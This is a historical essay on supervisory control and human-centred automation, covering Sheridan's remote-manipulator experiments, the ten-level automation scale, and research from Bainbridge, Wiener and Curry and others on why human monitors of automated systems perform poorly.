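# Human-centred automation and keeping the human in the decision and control loop: Sheridan, Billings and their critics

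## 1951–1977: Control loops, remote manipulators and the idea of a human supervisor

Human-centred automation is the doctrine that engineers should design automatic systems around the people who operate them and are responsible for what the systems do. Charles Billings of NASA, the American space agency, set out its best-known version in 1991, for airliners. Its most familiar rule, to keep a human "in the loop", has since spread to the law on artificial intelligence.

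The word "loop" comes from control engineering, and it entered the study of human work partly through experiments with remotely operated mechanical arms. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of engineering and applied psychology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran or supervised many of those experiments from the early 1960s on. He named the resulting arrangement "supervisory control", and three decades later he criticised the phrase "human-centred automation" in detail.

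### The driver's two loops

A driver keeping a car in its lane sees how far it has drifted from the middle, turns the wheel a little, sees the result and adjusts again. This is a feedback control loop, a cycle of sensing a system's state, comparing it with a goal, acting, and sensing the result. The driver does not need to know what causes the drift, because the same small turn of the wheel can correct for a gust of wind or a soft tyre.

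How often the driver must correct depends on the road and the speed. Engineers use "bandwidth" to mean how fast a task changes and so how often it needs correction. A winding lane has a higher bandwidth than a straight motorway. *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), a NASA study of remote control over long distances, used a tracking task with a known bandwidth. The target's motion combined four sine waves, the fastest of which ran at up to 16 cycles a minute, or one cycle every 3.75 seconds.

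The same driver also runs a slower cycle, the decision loop, to choose goals and actions such as where to go, whether to overtake and when to stop for the night. The control loop carries out these choices by continuous correction. A person can leave one loop and stay in the other. With cruise control, for instance, the driver still chooses the speed but no longer makes the corrections that maintain it.

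Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, classifies people by how much control they have. Someone driving a manual car through rush-hour traffic has direct control and is in the loop. Someone who has switched on automatic lane-centring and watches it, ready to take the wheel, is on the loop. Barshi's example of people out of the loop is Tesla owners who have fallen asleep at the wheel with such features running. Researchers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who is awake and on duty but has lost track of what the system is doing, and so is slow to take over. When applied to the decision loop, "in the loop" also covers anyone whose decision or action is a necessary step, such as a manager who must approve each payment but never operates the machinery that makes it.

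### Why delay defeats direct control

Suppose the driver sees the road only through a camera whose picture arrives late. Call the error *e*, the delay *T*, and the gain *K*, which is how strongly the driver corrects for each unit of error. The simplest model of the loop is

de/dt = −K · e(t − T)

so that the correction at any moment answers the error as it stood *T* seconds earlier. Without delay the error dies away at any gain. With delay, the driver goes on correcting after the error has gone, overshoots, and notices the overshoot late too. Whether the swings shrink or grow depends only on the product *K × T*. Below π/2, about 1.57, they shrink; above it they grow. Exactly at the limit the car weaves for ever with a period of four delays, because each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late.

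A delay of 0.3 seconds therefore allows a gain of up to about 5.2 per second, and a delay of 3 seconds only about 0.52. At the higher gain, the driver corrects at a rate that would, if it held, remove an error in a fifth of a second; at the lower gain, this takes about two seconds. Both gains are at the edge of stability. For the error to settle without overshoot, *K × T* must stay below about 0.37, which at a delay of 3 seconds means a gain of 0.12 per second and a nominal eight seconds for each correction. With that delay, a response to the fastest component of Adams's target would come four-fifths of a cycle late, so no one could follow the target that way. A delay of 3 seconds is realistic, since a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return.

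The model is crude, but people behave somewhat like it. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, credits the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues with finding in 1965 that operators adapt to whatever they control, so that human and machine together behave in much the same way even when the machine changes. Engineers usually describe this joint behaviour with a formula that has the same two elements, a gain and a delay.

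### Move and wait

Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, traces the mechanical arms to the nuclear industry, where Goertz developed "master-slave" manipulators at Argonne National Laboratory around 1945. The operator moved one arm, and a linkage made a second arm copy the movement among radioactive materials inside a sealed cell. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages, and closed-circuit television let the operator sit at any distance. In practice, the distances were short enough that signal delay did not matter until engineers began to plan work on the Moon.

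Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured completion times for a simple manipulation task with delay, and found that in some circumstances they could predict these times from measurements that did not depend on delay. William Ferrell, whose doctorate Sheridan supervised, went on to study more complex tasks. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that people could manipulate objects remotely despite the delay, which others had supposed would make this impossible. Most operators worked around the delay without prompting by making a movement, stopping to wait for the result, and then making the next movement.

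This "move and wait" strategy avoids the instability by giving up continuous correction. The operator makes each movement open-loop, meaning without feedback, and closes the loop only during the pause. Operators therefore never make corrections from outdated feedback, but each pause lasts at least one full delay. The instability returns when operators cannot pause. Sheridan notes that an arm that continuously pushes back on the operator's hand with the forces it meets does not work under delay, because the late push disturbs the hand that is steering. Operators seem to adopt "move and wait" naturally. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a later study of remote surgery with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, participants used it in the early trials, and the experimenters had to impose pacing and a time limit to suppress it.

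The extra time is clear from the results of *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966), a master's thesis under Sheridan. Three people, including McCandlish, steered a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and lower it into a narrow hole. They used knobs that set the fingers' speed. The table gives each person's mean time in seconds over ten completed runs.

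| Delay (seconds) | Subject D.B. | Subject K.C. | Subject S.M. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 91 | 72 |
| 3.2 | 119 | 127 | 120 |
| 8.0 | 174 | 198 | 167 |
| 12.8 | 260 | 230 | 287 |

The time for a run grows roughly linearly, by 11 to 17 seconds for each second of delay. If each wait lasts one delay, that is 11 to 17 waits a run. One subject, D.B., also cut his speed by about half on the large movements so that he could see the start of a movement before finishing it. In terms of the calculation above, he lowered his gain. The other two moved at full speed, without visual feedback during the movement.

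McCandlish also tested how much the operators needed to see. An experienced subject who saw a picture for 0.6 seconds in every 4.2 did about as well with a still image as with a moving one. McCandlish inferred that a narrow communication channel might be enough, or that several operators could share a channel.

### From operator to supervisor

Engineers had two broad ways to improve on move and wait. One keeps the person in the control loop and hides the delay. A computer uses a model to predict where the arm will be and immediately draws it over the delayed video, and the operator steers by the drawing. Sheridan's laboratory later showed that such predictive displays could save several cycles of waiting. However, the displays are only as good as the model, and an arm is easier to model than the unfamiliar ground it is touching.

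The other way is to move the fast loop to the remote end. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), writing in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, proposed a remote unit under computer control that could make limited decisions of its own while people supervised it from home base. The benefit follows from the same inequality. A computer beside the arm might have a delay of a hundredth of a second, which allows a gain of up to 157 per second. The person on Earth still has a delay of 3 seconds, but now revises goals every few minutes, at a gain of perhaps 0.01 per second. The product of that gain and delay is 0.03, far below the limit, so the delay hardly matters at the human's lower bandwidth.

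A local loop is also useful when there is no delay. Sheridan points out that avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object may require an arm to react faster than a distant human can. Whitney (1968), in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, another MIT thesis under Sheridan, adds that manipulators were clumsy and gave little feedback even to an operator close by.

In an early test of the idea, McCandlish gave the simulated fingers three automatic routines: one to grasp and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower the block and let go. The operator could call a routine and switch it off midway. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, the routines cut the number of commands from about 30 to 20 for D.B. and from 24 to 16 for K.C. Both men found the work much easier, but they did not finish faster, even though the routines removed many of the waits. K.C.'s mean time rose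 from 230 to 286 seconds. Without delay, the routines made the job take about 50 percent longer, which annoyed both subjects.

McCandlish's experiment cannot settle much, because it had only two subjects moving a flat block on a screen. Still, some of his remarks are striking given what researchers later found about people who supervise machines. When the subjects first got the routines, they assumed that they now only had to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and times. Once D.B. was used to the routines, he objected to working without them, although he then did slightly better unaided than he had before. McCandlish also saw some evidence in the error counts that the routines made people careless, but this evidence is weak because his own statistical test found no significant difference in errors.

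Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, later gave supervisory control a fixed definition. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors. They also allow a looser form, in which the computer processes data for display and turns the operator's commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback to the supervisor. In their view, such a system can never be completely closed, because the human must be able to set subgoals.

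Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short essay, breaks the supervisor's work into six functions. A person in charge of an arm on the Moon would go through them in roughly this order:

1. Planning: choosing which rock to collect and what the arm must not hit.
2. Programming, which Sheridan elsewhere calls teaching: putting the plan into a form the computer can execute.
3. Monitoring: watching the computer carry it out.
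4. Diagnosing: working out why the gripper has closed on nothing.
5. Intervening: giving a new instruction, or taking over the arm by hand.
6. Learning: using the experience to make a better plan next time.

The number of functions varies between Sheridan's texts. Counting diagnosing and intervening as one function leaves five, and Sheridan and Hennessy use a cycle of five steps. More importantly, the functions put the person in different positions relative to the loops. Someone who plans is in the decision loop, while someone who monitors is on the loop and may have to enter the control loop at short notice to intervene.

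McCandlish wanted a programming language rich enough for the human to become a supervisor rather than an operator. But he quoted a warning from the Soviet computer scientist A. P. Yershov that the closer such a language comes to ordinary speech, the more work people must do to fit what they mean to what the formal system can accept. Sheridan and Ferrell presented their work on remote "computer-manipulators" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1969, and artificial intelligence researchers soon began working on the planning as well. In his history of the field, Sheridan wonders whether the human's last role might be to decide what is good and what is not.

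### The Fitts list

Supervisory control gives quick, repetitive correction to the machine and judgement to the person. Psychologists had drawn up the grounds for such a split more than a decade earlier, with air traffic control in mind. Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited, compared what people and machines each do better. The comparison became known as the Fitts list. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces both halves, which come to this:

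| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
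| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Both headings in the original limit the claim to "present-day" machines, and several entries, such as the one on long-term storage, are now out of date.

The Fitts list became the standard reference for function allocation, which means deciding which functions to give to people and which to machines. Inagaki discusses it alongside two rules that ignore relative skill. One is to automate everything that technology can automate and leave people the rest, and the other is to automate whatever costs less than hiring someone. Unlike these rules, the Fitts list starts from what people are good at, though later critics objected to comparing people with machines at all.

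Like the other two rules, it permanently assigns each function to either the human or the machine. McCandlish's subjects, by contrast, could let a routine grasp the block, control the arm manually, or start the routine and take over halfway through. Designers need degrees of automation to describe such arrangements, and in 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale.

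## 1978: Undersea robots and the ten levels of automation

The ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page survey of how people and computers could together operate undersea vehicles, and especially their arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm that a person controls from a distance. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work, which ran from March 1977 to June 1978.

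### Moving the operator to the surface

*Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979), a report that Thurston Brooks wrote as Sheridan's master's student, opens with the hydrogen bomb lost off Palomares, Spain, in 1966. The bomb lay on a slope beside an undersea canyon, its parachute still drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin got tangled while marking the spot and afterwards stayed at a distance, and an unmanned vehicle raised the bomb. Within a decade, the number of remote vehicles in use grew from a handful to more than 50.

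Safety and cost were both reasons to keep people out of the water. For an underwater welding job, Brooks and Sheridan estimated that unmanned vehicles cost the least per hour on the bottom at depths below 40 metres. But divers worked about four times as fast as any vehicle with arms, so a remote vehicle had to cost less than a quarter as much per hour as a diver to save money.

The operator worked from the surface, so control depended on the link to the vehicle. At great depth, a cable's weight and drag hampered the vehicle, but without a cable it had to send its signals as sound. Brooks and Sheridan take the speed of sound in water as 1,600 metres a second, so the operator of a vehicle 1,600 metres down sees the result of a command at least two seconds after giving it. An acoustic link also carried only about 30,000 bits a second, against 300,000 for coaxial cable and 3 million for optical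 fibre. They estimate that a coarse picture, 128 by 128 points in four shades of grey, would take another two seconds to arrive. (Four shades take only two bits a point, so the time is nearer 1.1 seconds.) Either way, the operator faced a longer delay than someone steering an arm on the Moon. At 6,100 metres, deep enough to reach 98 percent of the ocean floor, the round trip takes 7.6 seconds, and the highest stable gain for continuous control falls to about 0.2 per second.

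Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 remedy, a supervised computer at the far end, suited this link too, but in 1978 such a computer could do little more than carry out short commands. Sheridan and Verplank thought that a fully autonomous robot might be appealing but that engineers lacked both the devices and the understanding to build one. Fixed automation could handle the undersea tasks that never varied, but many tasks were different each time. Failures at depth were also expensive, which was a reason to design conservatively. They thought the quickest and most reliable course was to add modest computer aids to teleoperators and keep human sensing, movement, memory and decision, at least for higher-level planning and control.

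All of these reasons for keeping a human in the loop concern what machines could not yet do, and none concerns having someone to answer for mistakes.

### The ten levels

Most readers know the scale from a shortened list. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) adapts it from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The middle column below paraphrases that list, and the last column adds what a person must do before the action can happen.

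| Level | What the computer does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decide and act |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Choose from all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Choose from the few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Take it up or choose another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approve |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Nothing |
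| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

The original table filled three pages, and its title restricted it to decisions about "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan and Verplank divided each step into functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. They put the human's functions in one column and the computer's in another, with arrows showing which one had to wait for the other. At level 1, for instance, the human gets the options, selects one and starts the action. A footnote allowed for other variations, so the ten levels were a selection from a larger set.

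The wording changed along with the layout. At level 6 in 1978, the computer told the human what it was about to do "in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 list, the human has only a restricted time. Level 1 seems to have shifted too. Two industry wikis, Designing Buildings and PetroWiki, give wordings in which the human does everything except the execution, which a machine carries out. Wikis are weak evidence for the text of a 1978 report, but this version fits its subject, since an operator on a ship can act on the seabed only through a machine. Other writers adapted the list to their own fields. In an air traffic control version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the computer at level 3 ranks the alternatives by priority without removing any, so the controller can still pick the lowest-ranked one.

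### Closing a valve

Suppose a pipe on the seabed is leaking and a vehicle is waiting beside it. At level 2, the computer lists what it could do: close the valve upstream, close the valve at the wellhead, or leave both open and keep watching. The operator picks one and gives the order. At level 5, the computer proposes closing the upstream valve but leaves it open unless the operator approves.

At level 6, the computer announces that it will close the valve in, say, ten seconds, and then closes it unless the operator objects. Every level up to 5 requires a human act, but from level 6 upwards the computer can act without one. If the link breaks, the valve therefore stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6. Even when the link works, signal delay takes up part of the time for a veto. At 6,100 metres, the warning takes 3.8 seconds to reach the surface and the veto takes another 3.8 to return,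 so the operator has 2.4 of the ten seconds in which to decide.

At level 7, the computer closes the valve and then tells the operator. The operator can order it to reopen the valve, but could not reverse an action such as cutting a cable. At level 10, the computer decides whether to close the valve and may never tell the operator.

The operator is in the decision loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6, but only for this one step. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table assumes a human supervisor who starts the activity, because only the human can request options. Whoever sent the vehicle down to deal with leaks was necessary to the mission, even if nobody had to approve closing this valve. The step also contains smaller ones, such as finding the valve, lining up the gripper and judging when the valve is shut, and each could have its own level.

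### SUPERMAN

Brooks built a system that divided a valve task in this way. SUPERMAN, short for "supervisory manipulation", connected a master-slave arm to a small computer and a panel of buttons. The operator taught it a job by moving the arm through the positions and pressing buttons to record them, along with grip forces and simple conditions.

The computer had no vision, so it could not find anything that had moved. Brooks separated absolute tasks, such as fetching a tool from a rack fixed to the vehicle, from relative ones, such as removing a nut whose location nobody knows until the vehicle gets there. An absolute task takes the same joint movements every time. In a relative task, the operator placed the gripper on the nut, and the computer adjusted the taught movements to fit. Let the matrix A₀ stand for the gripper's position and orientation at the start of the lesson, and Aᵢ for its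 position and orientation at step *i*. The product A₀⁻¹Aᵢ describes that step as seen from the starting position, and it stays the same wherever the nut is. If the gripper next starts from B₀, the computer moves it at step *i* to

B₀ · A₀⁻¹ · Aᵢ

Brooks expected automatic vision to remain too unreliable for this purpose for many years, so the human was in the loop here largely to supply vision.

From that point the computer worked by touch. To remove a nut, it gripped the nut, gave it a half turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the computer let go and repeated the cycle. The operator could interrupt by pressing a stop button or pulling on the master arm. Because the slave arm had usually moved since the computer took over, while the master arm had not, the system had to realign the two before the operator could steer again.

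Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared SUPERMAN with four manual methods. Operators could drive the arm with switches, with a joystick that set its speed, with a master arm that the slave copied, or with a master arm that also pushed back with the forces the slave met. The experimenters chose six tasks:

- fetching a tool from a rack
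- putting the tool back
- removing a nut
- sorting 13 samples into two buckets by size
- opening or closing a valve
- filling a bucket with a shovel

Operators watched one or two television views with no time delay. They repeated each task five times in each condition, and the whole programme included 680 runs.

Supervisory control was faster than switches, a joystick or a master arm without force feedback, but slightly slower than a master arm with it. In every case it produced fewer errors than manual control, including collisions, dropped tools and lost samples. It also introduced a new kind of error when an operator pressed the wrong button and the computer delivered the sample to the wrong bucket.

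To explain the times, Brooks and Sheridan split each run into the operator's time to set up the task and the computer's time to perform it. The computer took the same time whichever manual controls the operator used. Setup took longer with the clumsier controls, but fetching or returning a tool needed only one button press, and these tasks gained the most. Operators using switches were so slow by hand that the computer saved time on every task. With the plain master arm, it saved time on tasks that called for a sense of touch. With force feedback, people were quick enough by hand that the computer rarely saved them any time. The computer lost time calculating paths and checking sensors, and it followed rigid trajectories, while people adapted their movements as they went. Brooks and Sheridan thought better programming could close this gap, since in principle a computer could copy the operator's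 best run.

Untrained operators benefited more than trained ones, which makes sense if the computer was supplying a skill they lacked. The valve and shovel results are weaker evidence than the rest because the only operator was Brooks, who had designed the system and had more than 200 hours of practice. The experiments also did not include the delays and poor pictures that had motivated the research. Brooks and Sheridan predicted that supervisory control would do even better under those conditions. That is plausible, but McCandlish's routines had not made his subjects faster even with a long delay.

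They also noticed that operators working by hand complained of fatigue and boredom and needed rests between runs, while those in the supervised trials worked back to back without complaint. They had not planned this comparison or measured it. The operators in the supervised trials were also busy much of the time, because the sorting task required them to guide the gripper to a new sample after every delivery. An operator with nothing to do for an hour might have complained too.

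SUPERMAN has no single place on the ten-level scale. Brooks and Sheridan automated much of the work but left almost all the decisions to the operator. In the valve task, the operator decided whether to open or close the valve, lined up the gripper and gave the signal, which is level 1 in the two wikis' wording. The computer then turned the valve and determined on its own, from the resistance, whether it had finished. That smaller decision is at about level 7.

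### Was a higher level a better one?

According to Johnson and colleagues, Sheridan and Verplank used the levels to describe a range of design options, and valued the intermediate ones because they gave some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. Johnson and colleagues also observe that people who reprint the short list often write "low" beside level 1 and "high" beside level 10. A reader could take these labels to mean that designers should move to level 10 as soon as they can, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman later criticised the scale for encouraging that aim.

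The reports from 1978 and 1979 support him only in part. They present human control as a response to the limits of current technology, with computers expected to take over some human functions in time. But Sheridan and Verplank also predicted that this would put greater demands on the remaining human functions and increase the need for good communication between person and computer. Brooks and Sheridan plot the degree of automation against how predictable the task is, so the right degree depends on the job. They quote Sheridan's rule of thumb that "we automate what we understand and can predict", and hope the supervisor will take care of the rest.

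Sheridan's group also described the partnership in a second way, without levels. Human and computer could share a task by working on it together, or trade it by handing over control. A computer that shared the task could relieve the operator or extend what the operator could do. When they traded a task, the computer could replace the operator or stand by as a backup while the operator kept control. The group found these distinctions useful for thinking about design but admitted that it had no quantitative theory to go with them.

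Each level may not give the computer more power than the one below. Johnson and colleagues ask who is really in charge if the computer can filter the options and the human has no other way of learning what they are. At level 2, a faulty computer might leave the wellhead valve off its list, and an operator who did not know about that valve could not choose it. At level 5, an operator who knew about both valves could refuse the computer's proposal and ask for the other. The level 5 operator only approves a choice, but has more control than the level 2 operator, who must make the choice but may decide very little.

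Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Researchers had applied a description of one elementary step to whole systems and teams. In 2000, Sheridan and his co-authors tried to fix part of this problem by applying the scale separately to four kinds of function. The original scale also had a gap, which Johnson and colleagues point out. Level 6 assumes that a person is watching while the computer prepares to act, but the table contains no function for stopping it. A veto protects the pipeline only if the operator is paying attention when the warning arrives and understands what the computer is about to do.

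## 1979–1995: Why people who only monitor machines perform badly

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The operators saw a light go out and concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve. No instrument measured how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was high even as water escaped through the valve. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

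These operators were at the panel and could overrule the automatic system, so a human was in the loop, but they lacked a correct picture of the plant. To help in an emergency, an operator has to notice the fault, understand the state of the system and take over with enough skill to correct it. Over the next sixteen years, researchers found that passive watching could weaken each of these abilities, although not under all conditions.

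Sheridan described part of the problem in the 1980 article "Computer Control and Human Alienation". In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) recalls arguing that computers alienated people who did not understand how they worked or why they acted as they did. These people did not quite trust the computer, yet sometimes overestimated its knowledge. His later example is an airliner that crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster but selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust levers, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control speed. None of the three people watching the instruments noticed, so for a time neither the crew nor the automatic throttle was controlling the speed.

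### Wiener and Curry's questions about the cockpit

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA had raised similar worries about airliners much earlier. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), they wrote that engineers could now automate many of the pilot's functions, and that the question had become whether they should. Airlines had strong reasons to automate. By one analysis, a 3 percent saving in fuel could raise a major carrier's profits by 23 percent. Investigators also attributed more than half of all aircraft accidents to human error, which tempted designers to remove the human.

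The accidents that Wiener and Curry collected made them doubt that people could reliably monitor automated systems. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami noticed that a landing gear light had not come on. They flew level at 2,000 feet on autopilot while the captain and first officer struggled with the bulb. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began to spiral slowly downwards. An altitude alert chimed, and a radar operator who saw the descent asked the crew an ambiguous question, but they did not notice in time that they were losing height and flew into the ground.

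In another case, in 1979, a small airliner had a device that turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind if an engine lost power, so that a hurried crew would not shut down the wrong engine. Just after take-off from Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was working properly. The crew then made the mistake the device was meant to prevent and shut down the left engine. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

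Wiener and Curry were not against automation. They credited one automatic system, which warns pilots that they are flying towards the ground, with a dramatic fall in such crashes after Congress required it in 1974. But this system automates monitoring and leaves the pilot in control, while an autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor. Designers can choose the amount of automation separately for each. Most of Wiener and Curry's questions concerned the pilot who monitors:

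- Does a person notice a fault sooner while controlling the aircraft or while watching an autopilot control it?
- Does someone who has been watching need time to warm up before taking control?
- How quickly do manual skills fade, and can regular practice preserve them?
- How does the reliability of the equipment affect the person's ability to handle a failure?

On the last question, they suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Pilots expect bad equipment to fail, and excellent equipment rarely fails, but equipment in between could seem reliable enough that pilots weren't ready when it failed.

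Wiener and Curry had only reports from airlines as evidence of skill loss. A training manager told them that capable first officers became inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on a highly automated jet. When these officers moved to an older type to train as captains, the airline had to double their training time on the route. Many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. However, Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had named lost flying skill as a cause.

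### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such problems were likely wherever engineers automated control and kept a person as backup. She drew mainly on chemical plants and similar industrial processes.

Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them. But designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major source of trouble in operation. The operator is also left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and few designers give much thought to supporting the person who must do them. The main tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

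Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, whereas beginners make it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge attributes the difference largely to gain and timing, which also determined whether the driver with the delayed picture stayed in the lane. An expert who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. Beginners have to wait for feedback after each action, much as Ferrell's operators did, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

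Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it better the more often they use it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would never have the chance to learn them.

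Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and must act on minimal information. Since something has probably gone wrong, the operator must also take unusual actions. The task therefore requires more skill than average, but the operator may have less.

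Bainbridge thinks people cannot monitor machines in the way that designers expected. She cites Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone must notice when the alarm has failed. They can also make operators write down the readings every hour, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

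Even an alert operator may be unable to tell whether a computer is right, because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can check. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable overall. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why they should trust that judgement to catch the computer's mistakes.

Wiener and Curry give a cockpit example of how much thinking even simple monitoring can take. An aircraft is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour. It needs 50 gallons but has only 40. No single dial shows anything abnormal, so a pilot who merely watches the dials will miss the problem.

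Bainbridge calls the resulting job "very boring but very responsible" and adds that it gives people no way to acquire or maintain the qualities it demands. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She supports her reasoning with scattered studies and examples but does not measure how large any of these effects is. Her reasoning is strongest for plants where the automatic system rarely fails because, as she points out, frequent alarms give operators practice all day.

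### What Bainbridge proposed

Her first remedy was to stop giving people emergencies that they have no time to handle. Who should respond depends on the process:

| Process | Bainbridge's remedy |
|---|---|
| Simple and cheap to shut down | Shut it down automatically |
| Can run for several minutes while the operator thinks | Let the operator work out what is wrong and shut it down |
| Leaves less time, but more than a few seconds | Drill the operator in fixed responses on a realistic simulator, and automate whatever there is no time to do by hand |
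| Can fail within seconds, without warning | Make the response automatic and reliable; if that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, do not build it |

To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers dismissed this idea, they would have to pay for simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators should also learn general strategies for solving problems. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The most successful automatic systems might need the most expensive training, because their operators get the least practice.

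Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak can hide it until the leak is beyond control, so the system should also monitor for unusual corrections. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes an early experiment that supports her. In 1968, Donald Vreuls and his colleagues made autopilots fail during simulated approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures when the autopilot simply stopped controlling, but 5 of 216 when it slowly steered the aircraft off course. A caution light reduced the number of misses.

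Bainbridge feared that a mass of flashing lights would confuse people, and Wiener and Curry counted 455 warnings and alerts on the Boeing 747. She also did not want designers to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. She argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if another method is technically better. Her remedies therefore give up some of the efficiency that companies had automated to gain.

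### Noticing a fault

*The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) describes two contradictory answers to the question of whether people notice faults better while controlling a system or while watching it. In 1969, Young had asked people to detect sudden changes in how a system responded to its controls. Those who only watched took two to five times as long as those in control. However, another person was controlling the display they watched, and that person's adjustments may have disguised the change.

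Ephrath found the opposite in 1975. In his simulated landings, where the faults were deviations in the flight path, people missed fewer of them and noticed them sooner on an axis the autopilot was flying. Ephrath and Curry found something similar in 1977 with 15 professional pilots who landed a simulator in zero visibility. According to Gawron, the pilots missed faults only on an axis they were flying by hand.

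Wickens and Kessel suspected that workload explained the conflict. They had five student pilots use a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target. The relation between stick and cursor was

(1 − a)/s + a/s²

The first term makes the stick set the cursor's speed, and the second makes it set the cursor's acceleration. The "failure" was a jump in *a* from 0.3 to 0.9, which made the stick act mostly on acceleration. Subjects pressed a trigger when they noticed the change, and a press within six seconds counted as a detection. In other runs, subjects watched an autopilot do the tracking. It had a fixed gain and a time delay, and the experimenters set the delay for each subject so that the autopilot's errors were about as large as the subject's own.

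Subjects reacted faster when they were in control, but they detected fewer failures. The table gives the results when subjects had no second task. A false alarm is a six-second interval in which the subject reported a change that had not happened.

| Subject | Failures caught while controlling | Failures caught while watching | False alarms while controlling | False alarms while watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
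| C.W. | 41% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| E.L. | 77% | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| R.S. | 47% | 53% | 27% | 28% |
| T.O. | 27% | 53% | 11% | 12% |
| M.A. | 50% | 83% | 8% | 6% |

On average, participants caught 48 percent of the faults while controlling and 69 percent while watching. Wickens and Kessel describe manual detection as only slightly less accurate, because their measure of accuracy also counts false alarms. They still judged manual control better overall, but someone who cared more about missing a fault than about a second's delay could conclude from the same figures that watching was better.

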